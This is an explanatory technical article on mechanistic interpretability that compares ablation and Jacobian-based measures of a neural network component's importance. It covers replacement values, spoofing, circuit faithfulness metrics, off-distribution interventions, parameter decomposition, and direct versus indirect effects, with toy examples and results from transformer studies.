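# Ablation and Jacobian measures as tools for explaining the internal components of a neural network

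## What do removing a component and nudging it each measure?

Training, rather than a designer, sets a neural network's internal numbers, so nobody can look up what a given part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out, have two main ways to test a part. In ablation, they remove or overwrite the part, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. They can also compute a derivative, which is how fast the output would change if the part's value moved by a tiny amount. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the derivatives of one set of numbers with respect to another.

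Ablation and the derivative measure different things, though the score each gives a component is easily read as "importance". Ablation measures how much the current output depends on the component having its current value instead of a blank one. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the component from its current value, regardless of how much the component is contributing. A component can therefore have an ablation score of zero and a high derivative.

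### One forward pass of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard design of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A forward pass is one run of the model from input text to a prediction of the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary.

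The model starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer then makes two additions to the stream, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write as follows, with x for the stream as it enters the layer:

- x′ = x + attention(x)
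- next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores how relevant the current and earlier positions are to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the vector's original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

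After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks or samples the next token from these.

Each attention and MLP block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. A logit is therefore also a sum, with one term per component, if we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation. These terms measure only what each component contributes directly to the output. A head in layer 2 may matter mostly because a head in layer 9 uses its output, and measuring that indirect effect requires changing the early head or differentiating through everything after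 it.

### What counts as a component, and what counts as an effect

A component can be any internal part of the network that we can measure or change, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a subset of the weights. It can also be a direction, which is a unit vector in activation space that may carry one piece of information. Directions are useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network trained to recover these directions, and the features it learns also count as components.

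*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, says that studies often leave their basic causal units undefined, which makes results hard to compare. In practice, people start with large components and move to smaller ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with the residual stream at a given layer and position before moving to smaller parts.

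An effect needs a number as well, the output metric. Take the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". This is the indirect object identification task, a standard test case in the field. The usual choices are these:

| Output metric | What it is | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Can rise because an edit merely damages the wrong answer |
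| Log probability | Logarithm of the probability of "Mary"; with the sign flipped, the usual training loss | Flattens out once "Mary" is the top guess |
| Probability | Softmax output for "Mary" | The same change in logit looks large or small depending on the starting point |
| Accuracy or rank | Whether "Mary" comes first, or at which place | Misses any effect that does not cross a threshold |
| KL divergence | How far the whole output distribution has moved | Also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task |

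The choice of metric matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on where the model started. Logits avoid this problem because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to linear in the stream. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The logit difference is also easy to convert into a ratio of probabilities. On the name task, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5, which means the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one (e to the power 3.5). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that plain probability can also overlook components that hurt performance.

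### Removing a component is an intervention

The formal idea behind ablation comes from the statistical study of cause and effect, especially the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observing that two things go together is different from changing one of them. Ice cream sales and crime may rise together, but as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) note in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, it is common sense that changing the sales would not affect crime.

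In a causal model, each variable has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and some noise. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x. X then no longer responds to its causes, but the variables downstream of X still respond to X. Economists had used the same method by 1960, when Strotz and Wold removed equations from a model to simulate a fixed price.

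A neural network fits this scheme unusually well because its computation is already an ordered list of equations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the intervention as computing every component before the chosen one normally, setting the chosen one to some value, and continuing from there. Outside computer science, the usual difficulty is that researchers can't run the experiment. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, dates his rules for identifying causal effects to 1995, and much of their use is in determining whether existing data can replace an experiment. With a network, the researcher has all the equations and can run them. The intervention certainly had the measured effect on that input, but it is much less clear what that effect implies about the component's job.

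"Removal" is also a slightly loose word for ablation, because later layers still receive whatever value the researcher puts in place of an ablated head's output. *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response and Dynamic cavity* (2015) distinguishes deleting a variable and all its interactions from a do-operation, which fixes the variable at a constant whose value matters. Ablation is closer to a do-operation. Ablation in the strict sense uses a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average over a dataset, and the choice between these can change the result.

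Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda show why this is useful with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations at that moment encode, among other things, that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component hurts the output if the component matters for any of these. To test for the landmark alone, one runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activation of, say, one MLP layer. One then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of the normal one, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Only the landmark differs between the prompts, so an effect points to components that deal with the landmark.

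The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the component's normal value is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether that value is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. The literature also uses "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" for patching or some version of it.

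### Nudging a component is a derivative

Suppose part of a network maps inputs x₁, …, xₙ to outputs f₁, …, fₘ. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes as input j changes with the other inputs held fixed. The inputs might be the residual stream at layer 5, and the outputs might be the residual stream at layer 20 or all the logits. If the output is one number, such as a logit difference, the Jacobian has a single row, which is the gradient.

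A derivative is still a statement about interventions, only about vanishingly small ones, and one gets it by calculus without running any of them. To say something about a larger change one has to extrapolate. If F is the output metric, o a component's activation and Δo a change to it, then

F(o + Δo) − F(o) ≈ gradient · Δo

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The error grows roughly with the square of the change. Setting Δo = −o, which takes the component to zero, gives an estimate of a zero ablation: the output should fall by about the gradient times the activation.

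The derivative takes less computation than ablation. Testing a thousand heads by ablation takes a thousand forward passes, while a single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, gives the gradient of one output number with respect to all of them. A full Jacobian with many outputs takes more computation because each row needs its own backward pass. The derivative also describes the network only near its current state. To cover a wider range, researchers either add up the Jacobian along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one or average it over many contexts. These are different operations, but both are called integrating the Jacobian.

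### Where the two agree

A very small network might have the output y = 3a + 2b, where a and b are the activations of two components. If an input gives a = 2 and b = 1, then y = 8. Setting a to zero lowers y to 2, a drop of 6. The derivative of y with respect to a is 3, and multiplying it by the activation 2 also gives 6. For b, both calculations give 2.

The two numbers agree because the function is linear. Its slope is 3 everywhere from a = 2 to a = 0, so extrapolating from a nudge to a removal is accurate. Real networks are not linear. The softmax inside attention, the nonlinear function inside each MLP and the normalisation steps all make the slope depend on where it is measured, so the two numbers can differ.

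Even in the linear case, the derivative alone doesn't give the ablation effect. On an input where a = 0, setting a to zero doesn't change y, but the derivative is still 3. The ablation effect also depends on the replacement value. If a averages 1.5 over the dataset, replacing a = 2 with this average lowers y by only 1.5.

The same toy network shows an advantage that both methods have over a probe, which is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a third component, c, always holds a copy of a, but y does not depend on c. A probe on c recovers a perfectly, yet ablating c leaves y at 8, and the derivative of y with respect to c is zero. The probe shows only that the information is present in c. Zhang and colleagues accordingly rate the causal strength of probing as weak, gradients as moderate and direct interventions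 as strong. Based on this example, I would add that the ratings describe the strength of evidence that a component affects the output, not whether anyone understands how it does so.

### Where the methods come from

Ablation is a term from brain research, where it means removing or destroying tissue to learn what it did. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, write that the method has been used for over two hundred years. They also describe the railroad foreman Phineas Gage, who lost part of his left frontal lobe in an accident with a metal rod 3.2 cm thick and later lived a fairly normal life as a stagecoach driver. As his case illustrates, a damaged brain or artificial network may still work so well that the missing part looks unimportant.

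In machine learning, "ablation study" more often means changing a system's design to see which choices help. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made ablation as a lesion to a trained network prominent with *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They set the activity of units in image classifiers to zero, one after another, and tracked accuracy. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned true ones. They also tested whether the units that are easiest to interpret, those that respond mainly to one class of image, matter most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In networks for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less.

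According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed that result for single units, but selectivity looked mildly beneficial when they ablated many units together. Redundancy between units is a likely reason. Ablating a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos investigated this by discouraging selectivity during training, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning in the early epochs.

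In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) disabled units in a digit classifier by zeroing their incoming weights. The classifier had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of about 94.6%. Removing one unit from the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5. Ablating two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This could not happen in y = 3a + 2b, where removing both components lowers y by exactly 6 + 2.

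Gradient methods began separately, as a way to explain a network's decision by measuring how sensitive the output is to each pixel or word in the input. These scores are called saliency. Zhang and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2017 for the two common versions, the size of the gradient and the gradient times the input. The output is also differentiable with respect to any activation or weight inside the network, so researchers now score neurons and attention heads in the same way. Zhang and colleagues treat such scores as a first screening and recommend following up with an intervention, because later parts of the network may cancel the influence of a high-ranking component.

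## What replaces an ablated component, and how much does the choice matter?

The follow-up intervention that Zhang and colleagues recommend needs a replacement value. Researchers have used zeros, averages, values from other inputs, noise and trained constants. The choice can change a component's measured importance by a factor of nine, and can make the same proposed circuit (a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out one task) look nearly complete or worthless.

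### The replacements

On a single input to the toy network y = 3a + 2b, zero ablation changed the output by 6 and mean ablation changed it by 1.5. To compare replacements over a dataset, suppose a is 1 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, so its average is 1.5. In the table below, A(x) is the component's normal value on input x, and the last column gives the average squared change in y.

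| Replacement | New value | Average squared change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 22.5 |
| Mean | Average of A over the dataset | 2.25 |
| Resampled value | A(x′), with x′ drawn at random from the dataset | 4.5 |
| Matched counterfactual | A(x*), with x* a copy of x that differs in one relevant detail (here, the other value of a) | 9 |
| Added noise | A(x) + ε, with ε random | 9 times the variance of ε |
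| Optimal constant | The constant that gives the lowest expected loss | 2.25 |

Zero ablation has the simplest rationale. Because components only add to the residual stream, an output of zero leaves the stream as it would be without the component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) cites a suggestion that zero ablation should be the gold standard for interpretability research. The usual objection is that zero is an arbitrary value. In the toy network, only 2.25 of the 22.5 comes from the variation in a, and the other 20.25 comes from removing a steady contribution of 3 × 1.5 that the rest of the network always received.

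How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the component. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, zeroed neurons in small image classifiers and found that using each neuron's mean output instead made the networks slightly more robust in a few cases. Many of their networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The difference was probably small partly because zero is an ordinary output for these neurons, which it is not for an attention head in a language model.

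Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output and removes what varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset determines what it removes. If every prompt calls for a name, for example, the average keeps whatever the component contributes to predicting that a name comes next. The average can also be a value that the component never takes, as 1.5 is here.

Resampling avoids that problem by using a real value, but the value comes from another input and can push the model towards another answer. In a linear network with squared error, resampling always gives a component twice the score that mean ablation does.

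A matched counterfactual is resampling with a chosen partner, as in the swap of the Colosseum for the Louvre. It isolates one detail, but somebody has to write the partner prompts, and a broad behaviour may have no obvious partner. It also isn't ablation in the strict sense, because the replacement depends on the current input. In the table, an input with a = 2 always gets a 1 and vice versa, so one could work out the original value from the replacement. Averaging over many counterfactual prompts, known as counterfactual mean ablation, removes this dependence.

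Adding noise also leaves some of the original value in place. Researchers have mostly added noise to the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", to see where the model retrieves a fact about it. Large noise can move the model's activations far from their usual values.

To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. With h for the activation and r for the unit vector,

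h′ = h − (h · r) r

Everything perpendicular to r stays the same, and the coordinate along r becomes zero. This is zero ablation of a single coordinate, so the choice of zero is again arbitrary. A mean-centred version sets the coordinate to its average instead: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · r) r, where μ is the average activation.

Researchers can also delete a component's weights. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that zero ablation of a head is equivalent to removing it from the model, and that mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed vector. They worked through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, ablated each component in turn, and deleted it if the KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose by less than a threshold. This removed up to 82.77% of the parameters, and the model could still do the chosen task. But they warn that simply deleting everything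 outside a previously identified circuit gives disastrous results.

### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that ablation does damage in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value can make later layers process the input as though it were a different one. It can also conflict with what the other components carry, producing a combination that never came up in training. An importance score is meant to measure deletion but normally includes both effects.

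Their remedy starts from what they call total ablation, where the replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, while noise and matched counterfactuals do not. Every total ablation deletes the same thing, namely everything the component carried about the input. If two of them give different losses, the extra loss in the worse one must come from spoofing. So one should use the replacement with the lowest loss:

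a* = the constant a that minimises E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; A = a) is its output with the component held at a, L is a loss such as the KL divergence, and E is the average over the task's inputs. Because a* has no closed formula, Li and Janson approximate it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No total ablation can achieve a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component is held at a fixed value a. A total ablation draws its replacement from a distribution independent of the input, so its expected loss is an average of g over that distribution. This average can't be lower than the minimum of g, which optimal ablation attains. The argument doesn't rule out spoofing, however. Li and Janson accept that every possible value may convey some information to the later layers, so even the best constant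 may do some harm of its own.

On the name task from the previous section, they ablated every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small in six ways:

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one's, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
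| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Li and Janson argue that spoofing accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss that zero ablation assigns to a typical component, and two-thirds of the loss that mean ablation assigns. The ranking of components is more stable than the size of their effects, except under zero ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the comparison because they consider it the best of the older methods where suitable prompts exist. The 0.907 figure from that comparison is encouraging but indirect, because the true importances are unknown.

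The choice of replacement also matters when researchers try to locate a stored fact. In causal tracing, they damage the subject of a prompt, restore one component at a time to its normal value, and measure how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6%. Noise on the subject lowered it to 12.3% and the optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%, which is consistent with noise leaving part of the subject readable. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of only 1.7% with the constant but 7.0% with noise, so noise produced a small apparent effect in many layers that seem to do little.

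Li and Janson also searched for circuits, using an algorithm that gives each connection a coefficient between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (intact) and adjusts all the coefficients together by gradient descent. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, replacing everything outside the circuit by optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling.

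They then compared these with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older ablations, the search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made circuit for the name task and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as a sign that careful human analysis had found the important parts, and that spoofing had made its circuits look bad. This is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-made circuits were good. Another possible reason for the low losses is that optimal ablation fits a constant to the task for each component outside the circuit, and these constants may account for some of the performance credited to the circuit.

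### One circuit, many scores

The hand-made circuit for the name task is also the main case in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when everything else is ablated, and the replacement value is only one of six choices made in calculating it. The researcher also decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which token positions to include, whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same set-up.

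Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had kept its attention heads and replaced the others with averages over prompts that contained three unrelated names. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections, so Miller and colleagues also ablated connections instead of whole heads. This raised the median score well above 100% at the token positions that the circuit specified, so the circuit separated the right name from the wrong one by more than the full model did. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while averaging over more prompts steadily raised it.

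The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives exactly 100%, even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points. The 87% is therefore an average, and the score on any particular prompt may be far from it.

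A clear example of spoofing comes from a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, it got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The circuit itself also scored 0% with these values. Miller and colleagues add that the researchers who proposed the circuit only wanted to find where recall happens, so the result does not refute them.

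Which connections belong to a circuit can depend on the ablation, even when the model's program is known. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of the model's connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the connection's value changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing it removes the position information and breaks the model. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when testing search algorithms that used or approximated resampling, and the algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer instead, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

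They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the name task, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to study only the choice between names. This conflicts less than it seems to with Li and Janson's claim that optimal ablation is the one canonical choice, because the optimal constant is optimal for a particular set of inputs. If those inputs all call for a name, the constant can encode that fact just as the mean does. Optimal ablation therefore improves on mean ablation for studying the choice between names, but to study why the model outputs a name at all, a researcher would have to include prompts that don't call for one.

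### Activations that the model never produces

Spoofing is one form of a broader objection, that an intervention may put the network in a state that no input would produce. The later layers' response may then reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will leave the normal range unless its shape is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured such departures with three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

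Moving an activation outside its normal range is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that maps a certain direction to zero, any shift along that direction has no effect. The move is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on every normal input.

One example is a network with three ReLU units that assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. One of the two normal class-A activations excites the first unit, and the other excites the second. The third unit normally never fires. A researcher adds the difference between the class averages to a class-B activation to try to turn it into class A. This seems to work for one of the two class-B activations, because the outputs then add up to 0.5. But all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit, so the network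 gives the right answer through a mechanism it never normally uses.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest point between the two normal class-A activations, and the effect disappears. However, that point is exactly the midpoint of the two, which also scores zero. The average of two normal class-A activations is not itself in class A. The check is therefore less decisive than it seems, and the example is also a reason to be cautious about using averages as replacement values.

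Researchers have replied to the objection in several ways. Grant and colleagues themselves use a patching method that learns which directions to swap, and they add a training penalty for edited activations that lie far from natural ones with the same intended content. On synthetic data, the distance between edited and natural activations was 0.032 after training on behaviour alone and 0.007 after training on the penalty alone, with accuracy still above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty reduced the distance without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

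Later evidence supports that caution. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions were misleading because they depended on those pathways. They scored possible warning signs by AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random misleading intervention above a random sound one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading interventions tended to be closer to normal than the sound ones.

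In a better test, Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every neuron in the later layers within the range it shows on normal inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

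They also applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the search for directions that control subject–verb agreement excluded those most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are somewhat reassuring, but the test would miss pathways that stay in range. All of these interventions were patches or edits along a direction, so the figures may not hold for zero or mean ablation.

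One of Liu and Chen's results gives users of optimal ablation reason for concern. When they trained the direction search on models with planted pathways of the kind that pushes neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. The optimal constant is also found by optimisation. It cannot carry information about the input, but it could lower the loss by activating something that is normally inactive. Liu and Chen did not test the optimal constant.

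Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, goes further and never leaves the set of activations that real inputs can produce. His coherent counterfactual ablation changes the input, little by little, until the chosen neurons reach zero. The step at each moment is

dx/dt = J⁺u

where J is the Jacobian of the chosen neurons' activations with respect to the input x, and u is the wanted change, an equal decrease in every chosen neuron that is still active. J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which gives the smallest change of input that achieves u, or comes as close as possible. The network then runs normally on the changed input, so its activations always fit together.

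However, the method no longer isolates the neurons it ablates, because everything else that depends on the input changes too. Bleher tested it on small networks that sort points in the plane into four quadrants. In a network built by hand, the strongest links followed the design, but they ran in both directions between the early neurons and the later neuron for the quadrant. Ordinary ablation of a later neuron cannot affect an earlier one. The links are better read as showing which neurons have to change together, rather than which neurons drive others. Randomly initialised networks also gave structures about as large as those of trained networks, so the size of a structure is not evidence of learning. The path can get stuck where a ReLU neuron switches on or off, even if a fully ablated state exists elsewhere. A language model would add another difficulty because its inputs are discrete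 tokens, so a smooth path between two prompts runs through inputs that are not text.

### Parts that one can remove in any combination

Most of the methods so far take the components as given and look for a good replacement. Parameter decomposition instead looks for a way to divide the weights so that removing the unneeded parts does no harm, however one removes them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that, on any given input, the important parts reproduce the output whichever of the other parts are kept. This is stricter than the usual circuit test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could be judged irrelevant under the usual test. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter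 rule. If instead either of two parts can do a job alone, the behaviour survives the removal of either one but not both, so at least one must count as important under the same rule.

Adversarial parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of matrices, each the product of one column and one row. There can be more of these pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and a remainder term makes the sum exact. A second neural network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. Training multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1 and requires the output to stay close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. A piece with g = 1 has to stay intact, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from absent to full. Penalties keep the importances low and favour pieces that matter on few inputs.

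There are too many combinations to test them all, so an earlier version of the method tried random values of m. The main change, described in the online edition of the paper, is to use gradient ascent to search for the values of m that do the most damage, and to train against those as well. A random sample is unlikely to include the one combination where two cancelling pieces no longer cancel, whereas gradient ascent searches for such damage directly. It can still miss the worst case, so passing the test is strong evidence but not proof.

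Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They compared the pieces with transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active features at a time. The pieces gave a better trade-off between the number of active pieces and accuracy in reproducing the model's output, and they were about as easy to interpret. They were also less prone to feature splitting, where one feature breaks into several narrower ones. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, which suggests that ablating one head at a time often splits the computation it is meant to isolate. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as they had predicted. The model is very small by current standards, and the training needs many extra forward passes,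 so it is still unknown whether meeting the stricter demand is practical for a large model.

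## When does an ablation show that a component causes a behaviour?

Bushnaq and colleagues designed their stricter rule for parts that cancel out or back each other up, but most ablation studies have no such safeguard. If zeroing a head lowers a logit by 2, the head was raising that logit by 2 on that input, given what the rest of the model was doing. If zeroing it changes nothing, the head may be irrelevant, or another component may have compensated for its removal.

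### Four claims about one component

The statement that a component causes a behaviour can mean several things:

- The component is necessary: the behaviour fails when a researcher ablates this component alone.
- The component is sufficient: the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything else under study.
- The component acts directly: its own output raises or lowers the logit.
- The component acts through later parts: its output changes what they compute.

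An ordinary ablation tests necessity, and the usual circuit test is a test of sufficiency. To separate direct from indirect action, one has to control the later components as well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use the standard definitions from causal inference. Let z be the component's normal value and z′ its replacement. Let m stand for the normal values of all later components and m′ for their values after the ablation. With Y for the output,

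- total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)
- direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)
- indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

Suppose a component with value a = 1 adds a to a logit, and a later component reads a and adds 2a. The logit is 3. Zeroing a lowers it to 0, so the total effect is −3. If we hold the later component's output at 2, zeroing a lowers the logit by only 1. The direct effect is therefore −1, and the indirect effect is −2. If the later component adds −a instead, the direct effect is still −1, but the indirect effect is +1 and the total effect is 0. From ablation alone, the first component would appear to do nothing, although it adds 1 to the logit and the later component subtracts 1. McGrath and colleagues call this cancellation "erasure".

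In a transformer, a component's direct effect on a logit is easy to compute by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix while holding the final normalisation fixed. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect, because information from other positions has to pass through a later attention head.

Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, isolates a longer route. In their study of the name task in GPT-2 small, they paired each prompt with a copy that had three unrelated names. To measure a head's effect on the logits, they replaced its output with the one from the copy and held all the other attention heads at their original outputs. Later MLPs' outputs could still change, so "direct" here includes routes through MLPs, which the definition above excludes.

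The researchers tested a route from head h to head k by letting the patched output of h reach only k, then recomputing everything after k normally. They could also patch only k's query, the vector that determines where k attends.

With this method they worked backwards from the model's output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive direct effect on the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the repeated name. Ablating one of these four heads would show that it affects the output, but not that it does so by changing what other heads attend to.

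### When single ablations give the wrong total

Even a correct total effect can mislead when two components do related work. Take two small networks, both with a = b = 1, and use zero as the replacement value:

| Output | Normal | Only a ablated | Only b ablated | Both ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y = max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

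The network with the minimum works like "or" because either component can produce the full output alone. Each component is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Ablating either one alone has an effect of 0, while ablating both removes the whole output. The network with the maximum works like "and" because it needs both components, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Ablating either one removes the whole output, so the two single-ablation effects add up to twice the output.

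The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops. It is +1 for the "or" network, −1 for the "and" network and 0 for a linear network such as y = 3a + 2b. When the interaction isn't zero, it makes no sense to read ablation scores as shares of the behaviour. In the "and" network, for example, a and b would each account for 100% of the output.

An ablation score also depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the "or" network, zeroing a has no effect when b is 1, but changes the output by 1 when b is 0. A researcher could therefore discover that a matters by ablating it after b, if they knew to look at b. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

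Philosophers and lawyers encounter the same problem with the "but-for" test, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The test fails under overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) says this term normally covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. The test also fails under preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. The "or" network is a case of overdetermination because both components are active at once.

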